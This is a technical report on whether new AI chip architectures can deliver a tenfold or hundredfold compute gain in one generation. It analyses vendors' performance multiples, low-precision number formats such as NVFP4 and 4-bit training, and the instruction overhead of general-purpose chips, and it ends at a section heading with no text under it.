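# Can a new hardware architecture raise AI compute ten- to a hundredfold in one step? The historical evidence

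## What would count as a one-step jump in AI compute

AI compute is the capacity of computer chips to do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) and other specialised chips, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Chip makers release a new generation every year or two, and they often announce that it is 10, 30 or 100 times better than the last. The question is whether a new generation, or a new architecture (the way a chip arranges its arithmetic circuits and memory), can raise AI compute by that much in one step.

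Forecasters ask about one-step jumps because many of them extrapolate compute as a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and the institute expects the scale-up to continue through 2030. Developers got that growth by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. If the chips alone improved tenfold in one step, and developers could buy them in the usual numbers, any milestone a forecaster had tied to a given level of training compute would arrive about 17 months early, because a tenfold increase takes that long at 5x a year. A hundredfold gain would move a milestone from the end of 2030 to early 2028.

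### Peak performance and useful work

Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Large gains are measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a 100x gain is two OOMs.

The number format sets how many bits each number uses. FP32 and FP16 are floating-point formats that use 32 and 16 bits, and INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits. More bits give more precision but need more storage and computation. Epoch AI notes that developers have been moving to formats with fewer bits.

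An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies one pair of numbers at a time, while a matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a tensor core, multiplies small blocks of numbers in one instruction. Matrix units suit AI unusually well. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the standard design for language models, as a sequence of matrix multiplications with simpler steps in between.

The headline figure on a chip's specification sheet is its peak performance, the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Three numbers determine it:

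peak = number of units × operations per unit per cycle × clock rate

A cycle is one tick of a chip's clock. A chip with 500 matrix units, each completing 1,000 operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second, has a peak of 1,000 trillion (10^15) FLOP/s. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H100, the 2022 GPU that the industry still uses as a yardstick, at about 990 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers in its matrix units.

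The same H100 peaks at about 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 without the matrix units, and at about 1,980 trillion operations per second with 8-bit integers (INT8). Its 16-bit matrix peak is about 15x its FP32 peak, and its INT8 peak is about 30x. Comparing a new chip's 8-bit peak with an old chip's 32-bit peak would therefore show a large gain even if the hardware had not improved.

Quoting a chip's sparse figure instead of its dense one doubles the number again, because the sparse figure includes operations the chip skips when half the values are zero, as well as those it performs. For the H100, the sparse 16-bit figure and the dense 8-bit figure are both about 1,980 trillion operations per second, so the number is ambiguous on its own.

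Real workloads achieve only part of a chip's peak performance, a share called utilization. Epoch AI puts it at between 20% and 70% for training, depending on the size of the model and how developers spread the work across chips. If utilization drops from 60% on an old chip to 30% on a new one with ten times the peak, the new chip does only five times as much work in the same time. Better software can also raise utilization on existing chips, so comparing new software on a new chip with old software on an old one mixes hardware and software gains.

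One common reason for low utilization is that numbers do not reach the arithmetic units fast enough. A chip keeps a model's weights (the numbers that training has set) in memory beside or around the die, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can read them. Engineers capture the constraint in a simple formula, the roofline:

achieved rate = the lesser of peak and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

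The roofline model is named after its graph, which slopes up like a roof and then runs flat at the peak. "Operations per byte" is how much arithmetic a workload does with each byte it fetches. On the slope, a workload is memory-bound, meaning that the supply of data limits its speed, while on the flat part the arithmetic units limit it.

The H100 has a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of about 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so it must do 300 operations per byte to reach its peak. When it writes text for one user with a model whose weights are in 16-bit form, it reads every two-byte weight for each new piece of text and does one multiplication and one addition with it. That is one operation per byte, so the chip achieves 3.3 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak. Doubling the peak would leave the achieved rate unchanged, while doubling the memory bandwidth would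 raise it to 6.6 trillion FLOP/s.

Serving many users at once raises throughput, because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. With 100 users, the chip does about 100 operations per byte and reaches 330 trillion FLOP/s. Even then it is memory-bound, so doubling its peak FLOP/s would not make it faster. This estimate leaves out each user's stored context, which adds bytes to fetch and lowers throughput further.

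This problem has grown over time. Epoch AI found that the peak performance of chips used for machine learning doubled about every 2.3 years, while their memory bandwidth took about 4.1 years to double. If a new chip has ten times the peak performance but the same memory bandwidth, a program must do ten times as many operations per byte it moves from memory to reach that peak.

### What a multiple can refer to

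A "10x" gain may refer to performance per chip, per rack, per dollar or per watt, to the combined output for all users, to the speed for one user, or to the world's total supply of compute. These measures can differ widely, as they do for Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 Blackwell Ultra chip. Nvidia sells it in the NVL72, a rack that links 72 of these chips.

Per chip, the GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit FLOP/s. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives an estimate on that index for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps. By that estimate, the GB300 has roughly 25 times the H100's capacity for inference (running a trained model). Both figures are defensible, and they differ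 by a factor of ten because the first measures only arithmetic, which was seldom the bottleneck in agentic work.

Per-chip figures also depend on what counts as a chip and how the chips are linked. Some products join two dies in one package, and their per-chip figures count both. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of the same silicon in groups of eight. Comparing a whole 72-chip rack with an eight-chip server gives the rack a ninefold lead from the number of chips alone.

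The multiple changes when performance is measured per megawatt or per dollar. NVIDIA compares the GB300 rack with a server of eight H200s, which have the same peak compute as the H100 but faster memory. For one agentic workload, it claims up to 15 times the output per megawatt and up to 10 times lower cost per token (a word or piece of a word). Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark of coding agents in which the GB300 system sustains 61,400 agents per megawatt against 2,600 for the H200, about 24x. Per GPU, the same benchmark gives 57.5 agents against 1.4, about 41x. The difference implies that each GB300 accounts for about 1.7 times as much power as each H200. The 24x figure is more relevant to an operator short of electricity, and the 41x figure to one short of chips.

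Throughput, the tokens per second that a system produces for all users combined, trades off against per-user speed. A GPU uses its circuits most fully when it handles many requests together, as Tom's Hardware explains, but each user then waits longer. In November 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons published results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack. Nexithon Technologies reports that the system produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 31.9 for each user. With five requests it produced 804, or 160.9 for each user. Going from five requests to 1,536 therefore raised throughput 61-fold and cut per-user speed to a fifth. A vendor who compares a new system's throughput at many requests with an old system's at few can make the improvement look many times larger than it is.

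Memory bandwidth also limits per-user speed, however high the peak FLOP/s. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* put the combined memory bandwidth of a server with eight B200s, Nvidia's 2024 GPU, at 64 trillion bytes per second. If a model has to read 400 billion bytes for each token, such a server can give a single user at most 160 tokens per second when generating one token at a time. Designs that keep the weights in on-die memory aim to raise this limit, and their makers can truthfully claim a large speedup for one user even if total output increases little or not at all.

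The world's total supply of AI compute is a different kind of quantity, because it rises when people buy more chips as well as when chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of all AI chips has grown by about 3.3x a year since 2022. At that rate, supply rises tenfold in a little under two years, even without a jump in chip design. Capacity for a particular use can grow faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6x while 8-bit compute grew 2.6x.

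### Measuring a jump in years of trend

The significance of a tenfold increase depends on how fast the quantity was already growing. AI Impacts (2015), a research project that collected cases of sudden technological progress, measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, raised the speed at which a military payload could make the crossing by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

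For a quantity that grows exponentially the conversion is short:

trend-years = doubling time × log₂(multiple)

A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, and a hundredfold increase is 6.64. Epoch AI finds that chip performance doubles every 2.3 years when the number format stays fixed. At that rate, a tenfold step equals 7.6 years of growth and a hundredfold step equals 15.3. If performance doubled every 1.43 years, growing about 1.6x a year, the same steps would equal 4.8 and 9.5 years. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a compilation by the investor BOND, gives a rate close to this for each chip in leading AI supercomputers.

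| Quantity | Earlier trend | 10x equals | 100x equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip, fixed format | doubles every 2.3 years | 7.6 years | 15.3 years |
| Performance per chip, faster trend | doubles every 1.43 years | 4.8 years | 9.5 years |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | doubles every 4.1 years | 13.6 years | 27.2 years |
| Performance per dollar | doubles every 1.7 years | 5.6 years | 11.3 years |
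| Performance per watt | doubles every 2 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| World supply of AI compute | grows 3.3x a year | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

The per-watt rate comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The per-dollar rate is less certain because it is based on only twelve quarters of spending in Epoch AI's data, from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

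Every hardware trend consists of uneven steps, and a new generation should improve on its predecessor by some amount. Over two years, the 2.3-year trend brings a gain of about 1.8x and the faster trend about 2.6x, so a chip that improves by that much is only keeping pace. A tenfold gain after two years puts the chip 5.6 years ahead of the slower trend, or 2.8 years ahead of the faster one, after subtracting the two years that passed.

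This would be a modest jump by the standards of technological history. AI Impacts counted only discontinuities worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and classed those worth more than a hundred years separately. Computing hardware already improves so quickly that a tenfold jump in a chip would fall short of ten years on either trend, and a hundredfold jump would exceed ten years only on the slower one. But a lead of three to six years is very large for anyone forecasting AI over the next five years, so ten years is too high a threshold here.

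### The test

A one-step jump, then, is a gain of at least tenfold, in one generation, like for like.

A tenfold gain is about four to five times the usual gain from a two-year generation, too large to attribute to a good year or a generous estimate. "In one generation" means that the new chip is compared with the best chip on sale for the same job just before it arrived. Comparing it with a chip from two launches back counts two steps as one, and comparing it with a chip that was never good at the job mainly measures the old chip's weakness. "Like for like" means that number format, sparsity, number of chips and workload are the same on both sides. The quantity measured must also be the same, so a gain in per-user speed counts only as a jump in per-user speed.

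The gain from a smaller number format is best reported separately from the like-for-like multiple, which holds the format equal. If a model runs just as well in 8 bits as in 16, its developer gets a real gain from the change, so it is fair to object to a comparison that leaves it out. But designers can halve the number of bits only a few times, whereas they can keep adding arithmetic units for as long as manufacturing allows, so a forecaster who includes a change of format in the trend will expect a limited gain to keep recurring.

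Whether the GB300 passes the test depends on the measure. Its 8-bit peak performance is 2.5x the H100's, well short of tenfold. On Li's index its gain is 25x, which passes, and about 13x remains after dividing by the 1.9x that comes from linking 72 chips instead of eight. But that figure comes from a model of the workload, and the gain spans nearly three years. Epoch AI dates the H100 to September 2022 and Blackwell Ultra to August 2025, with the B200 in between.

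## Engineering analysis: what fewer bits per number can give

A chip that works with shorter numbers can do more arithmetic on the same area of silicon because each arithmetic unit is smaller. The throughput of the matrix units in Nvidia's chips has roughly doubled each time the company halved the number of bits. By a simple count, a circuit that multiplies two FP32 numbers is 144 times as large as one for the usual 4-bit format, so number formats alone could give a hundredfold jump if the whole chip shrank in proportion. The actual gain is smaller because other parts of the chip shrink much less.

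### Why a multiplier shrinks faster than its numbers

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand:

value = ± significand × 2^exponent

The significand holds a number's digits and the exponent sets its scale. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², and its significand in binary is 1.101. The first digit is 1 for all but the smallest values, so chips do not store it. A format's label gives the number of exponent and significand bits stored. E4M3, a standard 8-bit format, has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three significand bits, so it can hold 6.5 exactly. The 4-bit format E2M1 stores one significand bit and rounds 6.5 to 6.

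To multiply two such numbers, a circuit multiplies the significands, adds the exponents and combines the signs, as *Procrastination Is All You Need* (2024) describes. Adding the exponents takes little circuitry, because an adder grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. Multiplying the significands works like long multiplication, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Two 11-bit significands give 121 one-bit products, which the circuit must add up. Multiplying the significands uses more energy and time than the other two steps, according to *A Survey on Approximate Multiplier Designs for Energy Efficiency* (2023).

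| Format | Significand bits, with the unstored 1 | One-bit products | Reduction from FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | – |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 4.8x |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 9x |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 36x |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 | 144x |

BF16 is a 16-bit format from Google that keeps the exponent of FP32 and shortens the significand. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recounts how Google came to build it into its TPUs. Google's software was already cutting FP32 numbers to their first 16 bits to save storage. Its engineers realized that a chip could multiply these short numbers, add the products in FP32 and get the same results with smaller multipliers.

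### Where the saving goes

The H100's matrix units run twice as fast in FP16 as in TF32 (a shortened form of FP32), and twice as fast again in 8-bit formats. On the GB200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, FP8 runs twice as fast as BF16, and FP4 four times as fast. Halving the bits doubles the speed each time, although the multiplier circuit shrinks by a factor of four or more.

Much of the difference lies in the accumulator, the circuit that keeps a running total. Matrix multiplication consists of long sums of products, and the total needs far more bits than the inputs. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) gives a width of 27 bits for 8-bit integers, with 15 bits for a product and 12 more to leave room for adding thousands of products. The same calculation gives 19 bits for 4-bit integers, so halving the input width narrows the accumulator by only 30%. Floating-point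 designs often do not narrow it at all. In the 4-bit unit that *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) describes, the products have 16 bits and the running total is in FP32.

*WrapNet* (2020) measured the effect on complete circuit layouts. Its baseline unit multiplied two 8-bit integers and added the result to a 32-bit accumulator. A multiplier for a 3-bit and a 1-bit number needed only about 1/32 of the area for the same throughput. But the whole unit shrank only from 199 to 105 square micrometers per billion operations a second, and the accumulator's share of that area rose from 46% to 89%.

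Even within a floating-point multiplier, some parts shrink less than others when numbers have fewer bits. *Jack Unit* (2025) found that the significand circuit takes up 73.3% of a BF16 multiplier but only 53.8% of an FP8 one. If that circuit shrinks fourfold, as the count of one-bit products suggests, these shares imply that the whole multiplier, excluding the accumulator, shrinks about threefold.

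Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *INT v.s. FP* that their complete 4-bit floating-point matrix unit needs 0.54 times the area and 0.55 times the energy of their 8-bit one at equal throughput. Moving from 8 bits to 4 in the same area would therefore give about 1.85 times the throughput, close to the doubling on Nvidia's specification sheets.

Registers and wiring also set a limit, because they have to carry every bit of every input to the multipliers. On the H100, TF32 runs at half the speed of FP16, although both have an 11-bit significand and so need the same size of multiplier. The most likely explanation is that the chip can deliver only half as many TF32 numbers per cycle, because each takes up 32 bits in memory instead of 16. The amount of data falls in proportion to the number of bits, while the size of the multiplier falls with the square of that number, so below a certain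 width the supply of data matters more than the size of the multiplier.

Two published speedups are larger than the doubling would give, but both include gains that don't come from shorter numbers. Epoch AI found that chips run on average about 8 times as fast in FP16, 13 times in INT8 and 18 times in INT4 as in FP32. The lower-precision figures use the matrix units and the FP32 figures do not, so the step from FP32 to FP16 includes the gain from a different kind of circuit. The GB300 runs FP4 at three times the speed of FP8 instead of twice. Its numbers are no shorter than the GB200's, so the additional factor of 1.5 must come from the design of the chip.

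### Block scaling and the true number of bits

E2M1 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A model's numbers rarely fit that range, so software groups them into small blocks and divides each block by a scale factor that brings its largest value close to 6. The chip stores the factor with the block and multiplies by it after the 4-bit arithmetic.

The two main 4-bit formats differ in their scale factors. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses one 8-bit factor for every 32 numbers and allows only powers of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses one 8-bit factor in E4M3 form for every 16 numbers, and one FP32 factor for the whole matrix. If the largest number in a block is 0.9, the ideal factor is 0.15, which scales 0.9 to 6, the largest value either format's 4-bit numbers can hold. MXFP4 has to round the factor up to 0.25, so 0.9 becomes 3.6, rounds to 4 and decodes to 1.0, an error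 of 11%. Ignoring the matrix-wide factor, NVFP4 can use 0.15625, so 0.9 decodes to 0.9375, an error of 4%.

Counting the scale factors, the true sizes are

MXFP4: 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value
NVFP4: 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per value

A model in NVFP4 thus takes up 3.6 times less memory than in BF16, instead of 4 times less. The finer scaling adds little circuit area. *M2XFP* (2026) reports that an NVFP4 processing tile is 2.3% larger than an MXFP4 one.

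Small blocks help because a very large number requires a large scale factor, which can make the other numbers in its block round to zero. In a smaller block, fewer numbers share that factor. Chen and colleagues measured the ratio of the largest value to the typical (root-mean-square) value in data from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In three quarters of cases, the ratio was below 12 when an entire row or column shared one factor, below 3 in blocks of 32, and below 2.4 in blocks of 16.

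### Training with fewer bits

Training is the harder test of a format, because rounding errors can build up over millions of small adjustments to the weights. Sixteen-bit training was standard when *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) showed that a range of models trained in 8 bits could match it. Two years later, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to work out how far the trend could go. They trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits and found that lower precision acts like a loss of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights):

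N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the actual number of parameters, P the number of bits, and γ a constant they fitted to the results. They assumed that training compute is proportional to N, P and the amount of data. Going from 16 bits to 4 then cuts compute to a quarter, but the gain disappears if the model has to be four times as large to perform as well. They estimated that this would happen somewhere below 4 bits, and that 7 to 8 bits gave the best performance for a given amount of compute.

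That estimate now looks too cautious. It comes from a formula that Kumar and colleagues fitted to integer formats and tested on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula is a poor fit for training in low-bit floating-point formats, because the exponent, the significand and the block size each have their own effect.

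Nvidia then tried 4 bits at a much larger scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 with the same model trained in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss, its error in predicting text, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. Its average on coding tests was about three points lower, which Nvidia suspects is noise.

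The result depended on several corrections. One, the random Hadamard transform, mixes each unusually large value with its neighbors before rounding. Another, stochastic rounding, rounds 2.4 up to 3 with 40% probability and down to 2 otherwise, so the errors average out. Most of the matrix multiplication takes place in the linear layers, and Nvidia kept 16% of these layers in BF16. When it put all of them in 4 bits, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling.

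Those BF16 layers reduce the speedup considerably. If the linear layers made up all the work and each needed the same amount of computation, a GB200 would do 84% of it at four times the BF16 speed and 16% at the BF16 speed. The run would take 0.84/4 + 0.16 = 0.37 of the time of an all-BF16 run, a speedup of 2.7x. The speedup over an FP8 run that kept the same layers in BF16 would be about 1.6x. Both figures are optimistic, because Nvidia also left attention (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another) and several other steps in 16 or 32 bits.

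In 2026, 4-bit training reached the size of leading open models. Nvidia used NVFP4 to train the 120-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and then the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens. At three points in the larger model's training, Nvidia made copies and continued training them in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies. A full BF16 run would be a stricter comparison, because each copy started from weights already trained in 4-bit on trillions of tokens. Nvidia again kept the last 15% of the network in higher precision, along with the attention layers and some other parts.

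Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested whether better methods could remove the need for those exceptions. They combined the best techniques from earlier work and trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens each. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, the loss was less than 1.2% above that of full BF16 training for the smaller model and less than 0.81% above it for the larger one. With every linear layer in 4 bits, the smaller model diverged after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the methods also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first, so a short demonstration of an even smaller format would be weak evidence.

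Loss may also understate the harm from lower precision. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on invented biographies and varied how often each person appeared. With simulated NVFP4 arithmetic, a model had to see a fact 1.32 times as often as a BF16 model to learn it equally well, though its loss was only 0.5% higher. When they mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, the factor was 1.52 and the loss gap was 2%. If these factors held for large models, training longer to make up the difference would reduce the GB200's fourfold speedup over BF16 to between 2.6x and 3x. The main results come from models of about 40 million parameters, so they are a reason to test large models on rare facts, but not yet to apply these factors to them.

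### Running a model with fewer bits

Inference tolerates short numbers better than training does. Text generation is often memory-bound, so reading 4.5 bits per weight instead of 16 can speed it up even if the arithmetic is no faster. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a model the company converted to NVFP4 after training kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 version's accuracy across 36 benchmarks. In a test of interactive agent work, the 4-bit version had 2.43 times the throughput. This gain is well below the 3.6-fold saving in memory or the fourfold increase in peak arithmetic speed, partly because some of the model stays in wider formats.

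Kumar and colleagues found that converting a finished model to fewer bits does damage that grows with the ratio of training tokens to parameters and rises exponentially as the number of bits falls. At some point, further training makes the converted model worse. Many developers therefore use quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to the rounding.

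Developers also choose which numbers to round. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) compares 4-bit models from OpenAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. The developers stored the experts' weights in 4 bits because those weights take up most of the memory, and kept nearly everything else in 8 or 16 bits.

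A 4-bit model of this kind may still do its arithmetic in 8 bits. During its quantization-aware training, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rounds the experts' weights to FP4 and then converts them to FP8 for the calculation. A later DeepSeek model combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, the intermediate results that flow between layers. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) reduced those activations to 4 bits as well, so that the model could use the faster FP4 circuits in Nvidia's Rubin chips. Until the activations are also 4-bit, a model gains less from a chip than the chip's peak FP4 speed suggests.

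### How many halvings remain

Going from FP32 to FP4 took three halvings. Only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each still doubled the speed, the total remaining gain would be fourfold. Memory use would fall by less, because scale factors do not shrink with the numbers. With NVFP4's block size, going from 4 bits to 1 would reduce the storage per number, including its share of the scale factor, from 4.5 bits to 1.5, a factor of three.

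Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, call it implausible that reductions in bits per number could continue. They also calculate that GPUs appear to improve nearly twice as fast on a trend line from FP16 to FP4 as they do at constant precision. Nvidia's next step stays at 4 bits. The fast path that *VR-SparseQuant* uses on Rubin gains further speed by skipping zeros rather than using fewer bits.

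Ternary weights are one possible way around the limit. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1, which takes about 1.58 bits, and multiplication is replaced by adding, subtracting or skipping. Kumar and colleagues note that others have trained such models at scale, and that changes to a model's architecture can close much of the gap in quality. But switching to ternary weights uses up the remaining halvings in bits per number, so its gain can't be counted on top of theirs. The hardware also still needs an accumulator, and in the *WrapNet* layouts, shrinking the multiplier to almost nothing made the whole unit less than twice as efficient.

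Logarithmic numbers store only an exponent, so a chip can multiply them by adding. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, favored a version of this idea in a 2018 talk (Edwards, 2018, *AI is all about low-energy hardware says Dally*). He put the energy of one operation at 10 femtojoules and said that at such levels moving data becomes the main use of energy. The startup Tensordyne has since announced a chip based on logarithmic arithmetic. The idea would save less now than when multipliers were large, because an FP4 multiplier has only four one-bit products to remove.

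Narrower accumulators offer more. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) estimates that a 12-bit accumulator would need 63% fewer gates than a 32-bit one. When *WrapNet* combined its smallest multiplier with an 8-bit accumulator, the area for a given throughput fell from 199 to 20, a tenfold gain from lower precision alone. That gain is relative to an 8-bit unit, and today's 4-bit units already achieve nearly twofold, so perhaps fivefold remains. The figure also covers only the arithmetic circuits. *WrapNet* tested the method on image classifiers, whereas the large 4-bit training runs all accumulated in FP32.

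Chip makers could get a smaller, one-time gain without cutting bits further, by switching from NVFP4 to a 4-bit integer format. Chen and colleagues found that a 4-bit integer unit takes up about 30% less area than an NVFP4 unit with the same throughput, and that with a Hadamard transform the integer format was more accurate on all 12 models they tested.

Mixed precision, the use of different number formats in different parts of a model, lets developers use fewer bits wherever the model tolerates it. Today's "4-bit" models are only partly 4-bit, so there is still some speed to gain. Moving the last 16% of the linear layers in Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run to FP4 would raise the estimated speedup on a GB200 from 2.7x to 4x, if training remained stable. But the parts that need more bits limit the total speedup. If 16% of the work has to stay in BF16, even infinitely fast arithmetic for the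 other 84% would make the run only 6.25 times as fast as one entirely in BF16.

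## Engineering analysis: what a different use of the chip's area can give

Besides using shorter number formats, designers can change how they use the rest of the chip's area. They can cut the circuits that handle instructions, replace circuits for number formats that AI rarely uses with circuits for formats it uses often, or build a chip from several dies. GPU designers made the biggest saving years ago. Most of the transistors on an AI chip still do something other than multiply, but many of them supply the multipliers with data, which limits the further gain.

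### What fills a die

An Nvidia GPU consists mostly of repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors. As Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, each block contains matrix units, ordinary arithmetic units, registers that hold the numbers in use, an instruction cache and a small, fast data memory. Some of the ordinary units work in FP64, a 64-bit format that scientific simulations need but AI rarely needs. The rest of the die holds a larger shared cache, controllers for the memory chips outside the die, and links to other chips.

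*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes a rough count suggesting that multipliers account for only a small share of the H100's transistors. The chip has 80 billion transistors and completes about 540,000 FP16 operations per clock cycle, or about 148,000 transistors per operation. A 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve FP16, that is still about ten times as many per operation as the multiplier needs.

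Most of that overhead is hard to remove. A multiplier needs an accumulator, registers and wires, and caches reduce memory accesses. Replacing the caches with multipliers would raise the chip's peak throughput but make it memory-bound more often.

### The cost of an instruction

A chip's power is its energy per operation times its operations per second. At a fixed power limit, halving the energy per operation allows twice as many operations per second.

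Older GPUs used most of their energy to fetch instructions, decode them and read their input numbers from registers. *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators* (Dally, 2021) puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule, pJ) per instruction in an old 45-nanometer manufacturing process. An FP16 multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a total, takes 1.5 pJ, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic.

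An instruction that does more arithmetic spreads the same 30 pJ over more operations. A four-way dot product does four multiply-adds for 6 pJ, which cuts the overhead to 500%. A matrix instruction spreads the 30 pJ over many more operations. The tensor cores that Nvidia introduced with its V100 chip in 2017 multiply two 4×4 blocks of numbers at a time, which takes 64 multiply-adds.

| FP16 instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic | Arithmetic plus overhead | Energy per multiply-add |
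|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ |
| Four-way dot product | 4 | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 9 pJ |
| Matrix instruction | 64 | 110 pJ | 140 pJ | 2.2 pJ |

The energy per multiply-add falls 14-fold from the top row to the bottom, with no change of format, but Nvidia made that gain in two steps. The dot-product instruction cut the energy by a factor of 3.5, and the matrix instruction, a year later, cut it by another factor of 4.1.

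Dally gives the overhead as 22% for the FP16 matrix instruction and 16% for the INT8 one, whose arithmetic takes 160 pJ. These percentages appear to be shares of the total energy, whereas the 2000% and 500% compare the overhead with the arithmetic alone. Removing all the overhead would cut the FP16 instruction from 140 pJ to 110, a 1.27x gain in energy efficiency, and the INT8 instruction from 190 pJ to 160, a 1.19x gain. Later tensor cores multiply larger blocks, so they probably have less overhead to remove.

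NVIDIA's own accounting gives a similar total. Its *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) attributes a thousandfold gain in single-chip inference performance over ten years to complex instructions (about 12.5x), number formats (about 16x), better manufacturing (2.5x) and sparsity (2x).

### How close GPUs are to a dedicated circuit

A circuit that does only one job needs no instructions, so comparing it with a general-purpose chip can show how much extra energy generality requires. *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011) compared a four-processor general-purpose chip with a dedicated circuit for encoding high-definition video. The general-purpose chip used about 500 times as much energy per frame.

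Removing the energy spent on fetching instructions would have improved efficiency by less than a third, and removing everything except the arithmetic units would have improved it by only 20x. Each instruction used about 140 pJ, while each arithmetic operation in video encoding needs a few tenths of a picojoule, so the processors' arithmetic units were themselves too large and general for the job.

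Hameed and colleagues narrowed the gap in stages. They first added units like those in GPUs, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. This cut energy use tenfold, but about 90% of what remained was overhead. Next they added custom instructions and storage for each part of the encoding algorithm, so that a single instruction could do hundreds of operations. Energy use fell to 1/160 of the original, within 3x of the dedicated circuit's.

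GPUs have always had the first kind of unit, and the matrix unit is AI's version of the second. If AI followed the same pattern as video encoding, GPUs would already have gained about 160x of the possible 500x, and a dedicated circuit would add perhaps another 3x. The comparison is loose because the two workloads differ, but Dally's energy figures also suggest that most of the gap has closed.

Some work benefits much less from wide instructions. The last stage of video encoding, which compresses the data one step after another, ran only 1.1 times as fast with the GPU-style units. That stage took less than 2% of the original running time, but a stage like this becomes a bottleneck once everything else speeds up.

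*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, suggests that GPUs leave somewhat more room for improvement. It presents a chip design called Galileo, which replaces the GPU's large register files and thread-handling circuits with simple cores and caches that push data to the cores that need it. In simulations, a 12-nanometer Galileo had about the same peak speed as Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100, the H100's predecessor. It ran a set of AI benchmarks 2.5 times as fast as the A100 in inference and 2.2 times as fast in training, because it kept its arithmetic units busier. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the H100 in inference and 1.1 times as fast in training.

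Galileo achieved this with older, larger transistors. The article estimates that moving a design from 12 to 5 nanometers makes it 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. On a process like the H100's, Galileo might therefore be 2.5 to 3.6 times as fast as the H100 in inference. The article also reports that Galileo is 3.8 times as power-efficient as the H100, but it lists both chips at 350 watts, which would make Galileo only 1.4 times as efficient. The benchmarks cover image recognition, speech recognition and an early language model, but not text generation by a large language model.

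### Why specialization pays less over time

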